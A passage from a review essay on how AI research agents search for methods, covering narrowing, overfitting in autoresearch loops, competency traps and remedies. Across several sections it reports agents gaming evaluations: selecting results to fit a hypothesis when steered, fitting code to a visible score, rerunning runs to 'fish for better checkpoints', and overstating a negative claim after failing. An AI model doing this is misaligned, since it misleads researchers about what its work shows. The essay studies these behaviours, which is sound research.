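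Alizadeh and colleagues also tried to steer the agents. In one version, they described the agent in the prompt as a researcher who believed that immigration reduces support for social policy. This changed some of the methods but hardly affected the estimates or conclusions. In another, they told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%. Codex supported it in five runs, up from three.

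The change came mostly from how Claude Code interpreted its results. In 12 of the steered runs, it never said in advance what would count as support, and it found support for the hypothesis in at least ten of them. Without the instruction, it skipped this step in nine runs and found support in only two of them. A broad search therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a lab asks an agent to confirm that its current training method is best, the agent could try dozens of alternatives and still give the answer the lab wanted.

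A similar experiment in finance found that agents searched more narrowly than people. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about how well a market works, using ten years of trading data. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, while 58% of human teams in an earlier study with similar hypotheses used relative changes instead. The agents were asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged them to fit a trend.

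Agents can also differ because someone designed them to. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), the agents used different models and had personas with different preferences about methods. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a later paper on AI data analysis, reports that these agents' estimates and conclusions varied about as much as those of human analysts, and that both the model and the persona influenced the results.

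### Why the answers differ

The task is probably part of the explanation. Statisticians have a fairly standard list of choices, and an agent with time to spare can work through many of them. Research ideas have no such list, so an agent has to think of the options itself.

The model also matters, and OpenAI's models were narrow in several studies. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap in breadth in Tang and Yang's results, and the three OpenAI models that Chen, Zhao and Cohan tested had the lowest entropy for kinds of gap. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran six models for 100 rounds each in the same research loop and counted how often each model changed a variable, or a combination of variables, that it had not changed before. The share ranged from 22% for GPT-5.5, the model behind Codex in the immigration study, to 48% for Kimi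 K3. None of these studies was designed to compare companies, but they suggest that a lab's choice of model could affect how widely its agents search.

Most of these studies also compare one model, or a few, with a whole community of people. Suppose there are 50 labs, each with two favorite methods of its own, and one AI model that favors five methods. A lab that hands its research to the model goes from two methods to five. But if all 50 labs do so, the field goes from 100 methods to five. The human papers in Tang and Yang's study represent the whole field, so comparing agents with them shows little about whether agents search more narrowly than the staff of a single lab.

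Using several models doesn't seem to produce ideas as varied as those of the whole field. In Tang and Yang's study, the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, compared with 0.599 for human papers.

Greater embedding distance also doesn't necessarily mean that ideas are better, or even very different. Bhushan and colleagues had people rate how much each of an agent's attempts differed from its earlier ones. Three measures of embedding distance correlated with these ratings at 0.50 to 0.64, and a fourth correlated negatively. A GPT-5 judge correlated more strongly, at 0.73.

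Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, tested whether the human ideas that AI tends to miss are good. They used college admissions essays, unusual uses for everyday objects and an interpersonal problem. Human answers that were less like AI answers did as well or better on all nine measures of quality, so the extra human variety wasn't just bad ideas. But more unusual AI answers were rated hardly any more creative than other AI answers, and slightly less creative in the everyday-objects task. The study did not test research ideas, but its results suggest that pushing an agent to be different may not make its ideas better.

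### How close this comes to showing a trap

A competency trap involves three claims, and this evidence bears on only part of one, the claim that an alternative loses only because the lab has not practiced it. If agents rarely suggest a method, they will get little practice with it, but counting suggestions can't show whether practice would make it the better method.

One run in *ResearchGym* comes a little closer to showing a competency trap. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the human method they had removed from the continual-learning task. The agent implemented it faithfully and reached 78.5% accuracy, slightly below the 80.4% of its best run without the hint. The method's inventors had reached 88.0%. An agent that judged by its own results would have gone back to the usual template, even though the other method was better when used by people who knew it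 well.

A competency trap could produce this result, but so could poor engineering. The agent's own template did worse than the best older method in the code, which reached 86.8%, so the agent was not especially good with its own template either. Nobody has tested whether more practice with the human method would close the gap.

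## Does narrowing cost anything?

A narrow search does no harm if it settles on the right methods. Two studies seem to disagree about whether it does. He and colleagues (2026) found that research loops kept returning to the same few kinds of change, and that more than half of the reported improvement did not appear on other tests. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) found in *FML-bench* that agents with more varied solutions did no better than those with less varied ones, and that the simplest agent almost came first.

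Both studies tested versions of autoresearch, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's short open-source research loop, which keeps a code change only if it improves a score. Very similar loops therefore overfitted badly in one study and came close to ranking first in the other.

### A loop that repeats itself

He and colleagues ran the loop on four tasks: training a small language model from scratch, teaching a model to follow instructions, improving a model's math, and rewriting the prompts for a model whose weights stayed fixed. The models had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. In each round, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a code change and a one-sentence description of its purpose. The changed code then ran on one chip for up to five minutes. The main comparisons cover 300 rounds.

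The team measured variety in four ways:

1. Surface diversity is the average difference between the texts of the 20 latest accepted changes, based on how many characters it takes to turn one into another.
2. The semantic cluster count groups the descriptions by meaning and counts the groups that have recently gained a member.
3. Mechanism entropy sorts the changes into nine categories, such as optimizer settings, architecture and data, and measures how evenly the 20 latest ones fall across them.
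4. Corpus similarity compares each description with 1.1 million abstracts of research papers and records the closest match.

Over 500 rounds, the number of semantic clusters fell by 50 to 70% while surface diversity barely changed, so a lab that monitored only the text of its agents' edits would have missed the narrowing. On the instruction task, the changes were as varied as an even spread over about 5.8 categories at round 30, but only about 3.3 by round 300. Corpus similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.72, although this measure agreed only moderately with researchers' ratings of how novel the changes were.

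By round 200 of the pretraining task, 74% of accepted changes adjusted the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule. In one run, the loop lengthened the warm-up (the period in which the learning rate climbs to its full value) from 200 steps to 240 at round 257, then cut it to 220 at round 289.

He and colleagues explain the narrowing as a feedback process. The model suggests familiar kinds of change more often, small adjustments to settings pass the acceptance test more reliably than structural changes, and the record of accepted changes then influences the next suggestions. In an invented example, 40% of suggestions might adjust settings and 20% might alter the architecture, with the loop accepting 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Settings changes would then outnumber architecture changes by two to one among suggestions but by six to one among accepted changes. If the model copied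 that mix in its next suggestions, the ratio among the next accepted changes would be 18 to one at the same acceptance rates. This would happen even if architecture changes offered larger improvements.

### How much of the gain carried over

To find out whether the improvements were real, the team used three tiers of metric. The agent saw and optimized only the in-loop metric. The audit metric used different tests and had no influence in the ordinary loop. The researchers calculated the blind metric once, after the run. Carry-over is the gain on an audit or blind test as a share of the in-loop gain. In pretraining, for example, prediction loss fell by 0.142 on the in-loop data and by 0.058 on the audit data, so 41% carried over.

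| Task | In-loop test | Audit tests | Blind test | Carry-over to audit | Carry-over to blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text like the training data | Other web text; last words of passages | Wikipedia articles | 41% | 39% |
| Instructions | 500 prompts, scored by a judge | General knowledge; following exact instructions | 500 prompts from another source, same judging | 46% | 42% |
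| Math | Grade-school problems | Science questions; competition math | Other arithmetic word problems | 38% | 35% |
| Prompt writing | Easy science questions | Harder science questions; common sense | Another set of science questions | 49% | 46% |

The team tested 12 changes already known to work from published training recipes, and 93% of their gain carried over from the in-loop test to the blind test. For eight changes designed to exploit the in-loop test, 11% carried over. This suggests that poor carry-over isn't simply due to the tests measuring different skills. The math results also support this, because carry-over was only 35% even though both tests used the same general kind of problem.

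*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes how such a gap can arise. An agent that repeatedly checks its work against one validation set may tune the model to that set's particular examples, much as keeping the best of fifty random seeds mostly selects for luck. Agents can also exploit a metric more directly. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran similar loops on Quran recitation data, once with an exploitable metric and once with the loophole closed, and confirmed earlier findings that coding agents write code to fit a score they can see.

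The overfitting got worse with time. On the instruction task, the gap between in-loop and audit gains more than tripled from round 60 to round 300. In one longer run of 1,000 rounds, carry-over fell to 31%.

A search can have high carry-over and still do poorly, because the gain on the audit tests is the in-loop gain multiplied by the carry-over. In one comparison, the loop drew its changes at random from a list that the model had written at the start, so it could not adapt to results. Carry-over was 74 to 81%, but the in-loop gains were only about half as large.

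| Task | Ordinary loop | Random changes | Loop with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (fall in loss) | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Instructions (percentage points) | 4.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Math (percentage points) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Prompt writing (percentage points) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

The ordinary loop therefore gained at most about a quarter more from hundreds of rounds of learning from results than it would have by picking changes at random. The last column shows that the same number of experiments could have achieved much more.

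### Widening the loop

The first of the remedy's three parts reweights suggestions toward neglected kinds of change. The model proposes eight candidates per round, and the loop chooses among them with weights inversely proportional to how common each kind of change has been recently. If optimizer changes made up 60% of the last 20 changes and data changes made up 5%, a data candidate gets 12 times the weight of an optimizer candidate.

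The second part is a memory of the last 200 accepted changes. The loop rejects any candidate whose description is too similar to one of them, before using computing time on it.

The third part is an audit gate, which compares the in-loop gain with the audit gain every ten rounds. If the gap is too large, the gate restores the last version that passed and notifies the model of the rollback without revealing any audit scores. There were about 2.7 rollbacks per run.

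| Version of the loop | In-loop gain compared with the ordinary loop | Carry-over to audit | Fall in semantic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 44% | 68% |
| Reweighting only | 99% | 58% | 46% |
| Memory only | 98% | 61% | 39% |
| Gate only | 95% | 67% | 55% |
| Reweighting and memory | 99% | 71% | 28% |
| All three | 98% | 79% | 21% |

Raising the model's sampling temperature, which makes its output more random, had little effect. Average carry-over rose only from 44% to about 46%, and the number of clusters still fell by 61%. A higher temperature varies the wording and numbers in the model's suggestions, but it can leave the model's tendency to suggest optimizer changes intact.

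The version with reweighting and memory is the best test of whether narrowing makes results worse, because it widens the search without using any audit information. Its blind carry-over was 67%, against 41% for the ordinary loop, with almost the same in-loop gain. Its gain on the blind tests was therefore roughly 60% larger for the same number of experiments. This supports one prediction of the view that AI-run research is heading into a trap, which is that a broader search finds changes that do better on held-out evaluations.

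The loss did not show up in the in-loop score. Every broader version scored slightly lower on that measure than the ordinary loop, so a lab that tracked only the in-loop score would have had a small reason to keep the search narrow.

The pattern held with two other models writing the changes and with a different coding agent. But the experiments were small. Most settings had three runs, and each experiment lasted minutes. The largest model the loop worked on had 8 billion parameters, and it was used in only one extra run. Longer experiments on large models could have less noise to exploit, or they could limit how many checks a lab can run.

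### A simple agent that nearly won

Zou and colleagues gave six agents 18 machine-learning problems, including learning new tasks without forgetting old ones and protecting training data against privacy attacks. Each problem came with working code for an established method and a score to improve. Each agent had three runs per problem and 100 experiments per run, for a total of 324 runs. All six agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so that only their search strategies differed.

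An agent's score is its improvement on a held-out test divided by the metric's full range. On one continual-learning problem, accuracy started at 27%, so an average score of 0.375 means it rose to about 65%.

Autoresearch, the simplest of the six agents, averaged 0.192. It is a greedy hill-climber, which works on one version of the code and discards any change that doesn't immediately raise the validation score. The AI Scientist v2 had the highest average, 0.193. It uses a tree search, which keeps many versions and can return to any of them. It also goes through four planned stages and keeps a journal of past experiments. One problem, making a model forget chosen facts, supplies over a quarter of both agents' totals. Without it, Autoresearch would be slightly ahead, so the two are best regarded as tied.

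Zou and colleagues then compared 12 features of the runs with their final scores. The number of distinct solution clusters per valid experiment had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the score, which is practically none. Token use and running time had no significant correlation with the score either. Scores were slightly higher for agents that moved further from the original code (0.12) and for agents that moved in fewer directions (−0.14), but correlations this weak could be due to chance among 12 comparisons.

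Early progress was a better predictor of the final score. Runs that made their first improvement sooner tended to finish higher, with a correlation of −0.29 between the step of the first improvement and the final score. The correlation between average progress over the whole run and the final score was 0.78, but it is high partly by definition, since a run that improves early and keeps its lead must finish well.

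Zou and colleagues call this early convergence, but on average the hill-climber made its first improvement at experiment 9 and did not find its best version until experiment 91. The correlations also pool all 18 problems, and any agent is likely to improve both early and by a lot on an easy problem.

### When greedy search pays

The hill-climber's results are very uneven, which its average doesn't show. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when improvements are dense, meaning that many small changes help, and stalls when they are sparse. They estimated density from the agents' score improvement per unit of distance from the starting code, and split the problems by density into two equal groups.

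They also built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, to test the idea. It begins as the hill-climber. If its best validation score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 experiments, it creates up to three branches from its best versions and works on them in turn. Each branch has to start with a different mechanism, not just different settings.

| Agent | How it searches | All problems | Dense | Sparse |
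|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then branches | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Staged tree search | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | Tree search from the best version | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving population | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of ideas | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
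| AIRA | Tree search that balances new and proven branches | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

The hill-climber ranked first on dense problems and sixth of seven on sparse ones. On sparse problems, an early first improvement no longer predicted success, and runs that made more of their progress in the second half did better.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The density estimate comes from the agents' own runs, so a problem counts as sparse partly because the agents did badly on it. About 60% of the tree search's lead over the hill-climber on sparse problems comes from a single problem, where results varied widely between runs.

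AdaptiveSearch's lead is also small. The tree search's three runs on the continual-learning problem varied enough to shift its overall average by about 0.011, and AdaptiveSearch beat that average by only 0.015. Zou and colleagues designed AdaptiveSearch after seeing how the other agents did on these 18 problems, then tested it on the same ones. Part of its guidance used a scale taken from the earlier runs.

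### Why the two studies differ

The two studies measured success differently. Zou et al. tested each solution on held-out data for the same problem, and the hill-climber's validation and test improvements differed by only 0.033 on average. He et al. tested on other benchmarks, which is harder. A change that helps with only one dataset would do well in the first study and badly in the second.

The runs also differed in length. In pretraining, He and colleagues' loop tried a broad mix of changes for about the first 50 rounds and narrowed mostly after that. Zou and colleagues stopped at 100 experiments, when the harm from narrowing may have only begun to appear.

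They also measured variety differently. He and colleagues sorted changes by purpose. Zou and colleagues compared embeddings of the whole program, and their method found only about three to seven clusters in an average run. Two changes with different purposes could easily be put in the same cluster if most of the program stayed the same.

Most importantly, He and colleagues changed how varied the search was and observed the effect, whereas the correlations in *FML-bench* only compare runs that happened to differ. Such comparisons can be unreliable. In an earlier *FML-bench* paper, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) found that more varied exploration correlated, sometimes weakly, with better results on five of eight problems. But the agents in that study used different models and tools, and one agent, Claude Code, completed only 7% of its experiments on average. Stopping that early leads to both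 little variety and poor results.

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) reports both a correlation and an experiment. In 11,000 runs on past Kaggle competitions, agents that planned a wider range of model types won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. The agents fell into a strong group and a weak group according to the language model they used, so better language models may explain much of the correlation. The team then ran an experiment on 22 competitions with one language model. Performance fell when they removed the instructions that encouraged variety and asked for similar ideas instead. The team measured variety only in the first five ideas of each run, and asking for similar ideas is harsher than the narrowing that happens by itself, but the experiment shows that a narrow start can lower performance.

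Together, the studies suggest that a narrow search works well while easy improvements remain and becomes wasteful when they run out. On the instruction task, He and colleagues' loop made 80% of its in-loop gain in about 154 rounds and gained only another 1.8 percentage points in the remaining 146. Under AdaptiveSearch's rule, that slowdown would have counted as a stall and triggered a wider search.

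An automated search arrived at a similar design. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let an agent rewrite the code of a greedy research agent and kept a rewrite only if it did better on hidden scores. They accepted seven of the 99 proposed rewrites. The final version divided its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it also tried to improve its best solution so far with a different strategy. It beat the original on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The rewrites also changed the agent's memory and prompts, so the wider search may explain only part of the improvement.

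On one of those benchmarks, a weather-forecasting problem, every run of the improved agent made the same family of changes and achieved almost the same large gain. The original agent's runs varied widely, and at most one of them found a comparable solution. The improved agent's results were less varied because it reliably found something that worked.

### Why this is overfitting and not yet a trap

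Gains that fail to carry over to a held-out test are a sign of overfitting, whereas a practiced routine's advantage in a competency trap would survive that test. Better testing could expose the gains that vanished in He and colleagues' audits, and nobody would have to practice a new method. *AIRA_2* (2026), for example, describes a research agent that uses one hidden set of data to guide its search and another to choose the final solution.

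The broader loop's larger held-out gains are closer to evidence of a trap, because they suggest that the ordinary loop was neglecting useful changes. Late in one pretraining run, the broader loop accepted changes that included a filter for very short sequences and SwiGLU, a variant of one of the model's standard layers. Both kinds of change also appear among the published improvements that He and colleagues used as a check. But these changes passed the acceptance test in the version the loop tried, without a long period of practice. A loop that rarely tries such changes is searching too narrowly, and it can fix this by trying them.

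A trap would require an alternative that does worse at first and better after further work. The most suggestive case is a problem in *FML-bench* about training an image model without labels, where accuracy started at 49%. The hill-climber raised it by only 0.3 percentage points on average, while the other five original agents gained between 6.6 and 11.3 points. Of the six, only the hill-climber immediately discarded every working change that failed to beat its best version. It may have discarded early forms of the methods that the others went on to improve, or it may never have tried them. Tracing the winning programs back to their first versions would help show which happened, since a trap requires those versions to have scored worse than the code they eventually beat.

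## Do agents abandon an approach that has stopped working?

A narrow search does little harm if an agent moves on when its approach stops producing gains. An agent in a competency trap keeps using the approach it has practiced because that approach still scores better than those it hasn't practiced. Agents in several 2026 studies stayed with stalled approaches, sometimes for days. They also gave up ambitious ideas after one weak test, and it isn't clear that practice caused either mistake.

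### Six days on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data whose correct answers aren't yet known.

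Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in API credits for running the model, and rented chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a top AI conference. They gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had handled almost all the engineering themselves, so the low scores came from other problems.

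After its pilot runs, the team required agents to explore for 48 hours before writing their papers, unless a subagent, a helper that the main agent can call on, rated the exploration as sufficient. The subagent's check was probably a weak safeguard, since it may have had the same low standard for "sufficient" as the main agent. The personality agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours of exploration. The first gave some basic positive results, and the agent stopped exploring after five hours without considering the other two. The alarm agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours.

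Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They had tested their boldest ideas first, using small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. They therefore rejected their best ideas on weak evidence and were left with the least interesting ones.

The agents also had AI tools review their drafts. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own review helper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems human graders later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. After its detectors failed, the alarm agent argued that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy but confirmed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. The agent was right to drop those signals, but it should have kept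 looking for others.

Both agents had enough API budget left to start again. The personality agent had used just over a third of its budget and the alarm agent about 40%. They could also have given the problem to subagents whose context didn't include the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

The evidence covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper and had no option to report failure, which may have pushed the alarm agent toward its negative claim. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made nearly the opposite mistake. It moved from one hypothesis to another, began scaling up a candidate only after spending most of its money, and ran out of money in just over two days. That is closer to Levinthal and March's failure trap, in which no method gets enough time to work.

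### An early success and hours of tuning

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes "exploration collapse", in which agents try varied ideas early, find one that helps and spend the rest of the run adjusting it. An agent might find in the first hour that a certain activation function (a small formula inside the network) improves the score. It would then often spend the remaining time on learning rates and random seeds.

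The study covered 20 scientific benchmarks in 11 fields, from forecasting forest carbon to mapping terrain on Mars. Agents started from the best published model for each benchmark and had 12 hours and eight high-end chips to improve it. They never saw the final test data, and a separate agent scored their work. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 by 4.4%. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, mostly with standard engineering techniques.

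Zhong and colleagues then gave two of the agents three sets of written instructions:

1. At the start, the agent read the literature and planned bold ideas in the role of a "crazy research scientist" who disdains tuning.
2. During experiments, it followed rules for keeping the chips busy and giving ambitious ideas priority.
3. Every hour, it answered questions such as whether it was designing creative experiments or "just tweaking hyperparameters".

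| Agent | Mean gain | Mean gain with instructions | Median gain | Median gain with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% | 20.1% | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.4% | 8.1% | 3.8% | 5.5% |

The means nearly doubled, but much of that increase came from a few very large gains; the medians rose by about half. On a benchmark about electrical power grids, Opus's improvement rose from 64% to 91% with the instructions. It recognized that the score followed from the laws of electrical circuits, trained the model directly on that score, and used the model's prediction as a starting point for solving the circuit equations. Codex went from a 5% gain to a 13% loss on the same benchmark, so bolder ideas carried some risk.

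If an hourly reminder can get an agent to leave its current approach, the agent is not very stuck in it. But the instructions also led to better use of the chips, and nobody tested the three sets separately, so part of the improvement may not come from exploration.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a recent human invention (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new way of training a model after pretraining. Neither had seen Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the human method used for comparison. In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or math, a model learns only from the score of each attempt. With SDPO, it also learns from text such as error messages, which explain why an attempt failed (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*,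 2026).

When Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress, both reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Such reruns produce overfitting, and they also used chip time that could have gone to another approach. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training, and with equal training time the figure was 15%. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report, which is effectively no improvement.

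Two later models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, come closer to showing a competency trap. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, even though the method works well when experts implement it. The agent may have needed more practice with SDPO, or it may have made a coding error that more practice would not have fixed. GPT-6 Astra built its method on a partial version of SDPO and got the highest score of any model tested, though still below the original.

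### Ten thousand experiments with returns to exploration

Some agents do change course. Automated researchers have switched methods when another did better, and the AdaptiveSearch agent was designed to widen its search when it stalled. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) provides the largest record of agents returning to exploration. It analyzes 10,469 experiments that Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran over 27 days to build a system that detects collisions in dashcam videos. The agents shared a leaderboard and chose among network designs, training settings and pretrained models for processing the video.

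For about ten days, the agents relied on models pretrained on still images. One agent then proposed V-JEPA 2, which was pretrained on video, and its use grew quickly over the next three days. It eventually appeared in 53% of all experiments and in all of the top 100. The agents could therefore leave a familiar method for a better one. But V-JEPA 2 seems to have done well almost immediately, whereas in a competency trap the alternatives do badly at first.

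Li measured the variety of the experiments with Shannon entropy. It was about 2.8 at experiment 400, fell to 0.8 by experiment 800 as the agents settled on V-JEPA 2, and rose to 3.8 around experiment 1,800. If the logarithms are natural, this is like an even spread over 16 configurations, then two, then 45. (A running total could not have fallen that fast, so the figures presumably cover only recent experiments.)

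Li attributes the agents' return to exploration partly to diversity requirements in their prompts, which periodically made them try neglected options. The study therefore shows that people can write exploration into an agent's instructions, much as Zhong and colleagues did.

Li also argues that the agents were doing real research, because the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, though it explained 50% in a sample with equal numbers of each architecture. Both figures measure how much architecture affected the score, but an agent could still spend most of its time on choices that hardly matter. The agents also failed to notice several bugs. For a time, the training code ignored the loss function they had specified, and people had to find the fault. Silent errors like this affected about 9,000 experiments, so the agents may have kept or rejected some options that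 the code had never applied.

### Practice, judgment, haste or memory

An agent could stay with a stalled approach for several reasons, and they lead to different expectations about better models.

| Possible cause | What should help | What to expect from stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with the current method | Tuning the alternative equally well | Unclear, since they would improve both the current method and new ones faster |
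| Poor judgment | A more capable model | Less persistence as ability grows |
| Haste | Instructions or training to keep going | Little change unless developers train for it |
| Limited context | Better memory | Less persistence as memory improves, even with the same model |

**Haste** explains much of what Kirgis and colleagues saw. They suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work more slowly. More time alone didn't solve this, as the alarm agent got a 24-hour extension and still finished with 59% of its API budget unspent. Greater ability may not solve it either. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) had agents submit samples for scoring to work out what a hidden judge scores highly. Fable 5 did best when it could get only a few scores, but it did not improve further at the largest budget and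 ended up about level with the older Opus 4.6.

**Limited context** affects some tasks. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on unfamiliar puzzle games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense old material to make room for new. The later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Forgetting could also explain why Kirgis and colleagues' agents acknowledged the exploration rules at first and later ignored them. But both agents failed in much the same way, even though a software fault reset the alarm agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's only five, with some context lost each time.

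The best evidence for judgment comes from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which compared 18 models over 153 runs. Each agent tried to reduce the number of steps a small language model needs to reach a set level of accuracy. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap, while Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

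Nearly all the models found similar ideas, but weaker ones abandoned a whole family of methods after a run with one random seed, or took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed, and removed parts of the recipe that no longer helped. Kimi K3, for example, deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after another change made them useless.

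This suggests that agents will get better at leaving a stalled approach as models improve, at least when they have a clear score and can run many experiments. Improvement may come later on less structured work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks and found that they still relied on first attempts in research. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

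A competency trap has to be caused by practice, and the timing of these decisions is evidence against that cause. The personality agent stopped exploring after five hours. In Zhong and colleagues' study, Codex typically committed to one long script within the first hour, then ran over a hundred experiments without analyzing the results along the way. Both agents had little time to get good at a method before they settled on it. Agents may also learn little from practice within a project. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which models kept notes on a complex board game and did no better after 30 attempts.

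Practice with one method can also build up in the code, where settings tuned for that method put any alternative at a disadvantage. Prime Intellect found that a negative result applied only to the recipe in which the agent had tested the idea. Opus 5 retried an optimizer setting under a new recipe and set a new record. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but helped together.

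Suppose a recipe needs 3,000 steps (the numbers here are invented). One change raises this to 3,010 and another raises it to 3,005, but both together lower it to 2,980. A loop that keeps only immediate improvements would reject each change and never find the pair. This is lock-in through fit. It resembles a small competency trap because an alternative performs worse until somebody adjusts the rest of the recipe to suit it. Fable 5 could get out of it with a few extra short runs. If a method needed weeks of new code and data to catch up, an agent would have to accept worse results for much longer.

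## Can variety be put back, and by whom?

A lab whose agents keep trying the same methods can give each agent a different starting point, bring in ideas from people, or reject proposals that are too familiar. Two Anthropic studies tested these remedies in 2026, with results that seem to conflict. In April, Wen and colleagues reported that assigning each agent its own research direction kept the team's ideas varied and raised its score. In August, Chen and colleagues reported that the breadth of a team's ideas did not predict its score, and that starting from human researchers' ideas did not help. The results probably differ because of how specific the starting points were and how much earlier research existed on each problem.

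### Nine agents, with and without directions

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a small model labeled training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model had to learn the task from those labels. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Each method's score, called the performance gap recovered, is the share of the gap between the two models that it closes. If the small model gets 60% right and the larger one would get 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the larger model to 75% scores 0.75.

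The two human researchers reached 0.23 by spending a week tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after working for five days. They worked separately but posted their findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code.

These nine agents were the "directed" team, and each got a different research direction. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes the team's description of the directions as "very ambiguous and short". One was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what the larger model already knows without using labels. According to Anthropic, another was to use tools for examining a model's internals, and a third was to reweight the training data. Nine more agents, the "undirected" team, got no assigned directions.

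To measure variety, the researchers had Claude sort each agent's current idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and changes to the loss function, and calculated the Shannon entropy across the agents at each step. If all nine agents work in different families, the entropy is about 3.2 bits. If seven work on self-training and the other two are each in a family of their own, it is about 1 bit, the same as an even split between two families.

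The undirected agents quickly converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed agents stayed spread out, improved faster and finished higher. Still, the undirected team scored a little below 0.7, almost three times the human score. The directions therefore added roughly 0.3, which is less than the undirected agents' lead over the two human researchers.

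Each condition had only one team. The study's confidence intervals for the entropy come from resampling agents within a team. Agents that read the same forum influence one another, so these intervals don't show how much a second team would have differed.

During development, Wen and colleagues also tried more detailed guidance. They gave the agents a large pool of specific research ideas that Claude had written, and the agents did much worse. The pool leaned heavily toward self-training, so the narrowing had happened before any agent started work. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but failed in practice, and the agents used compute on them that they would otherwise have redirected. More rounds of sampling and debate made the pool somewhat less skewed. The useful variety in this study came from people, and nobody tested whether Claude could have written equally good vague directions.

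### The failed transfer to a production model

The team's best method also worked on other tasks, scoring 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. Another method scored 0.75 on math but made code results worse, because it relied on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the weak labels are wrong and corrects them using the stronger model's own preferences. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report shows it had scored 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The failure therefore doesn't show that the best method would also have failed.

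Wen and colleagues think the stronger model's preferences were too faint to correct the labels, perhaps because their method of eliciting them was too simple. They also warn that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on. Assigned directions raised the score on small models, but it isn't known whether they would help a team find methods that work at production scale.

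### One favorite method for each problem

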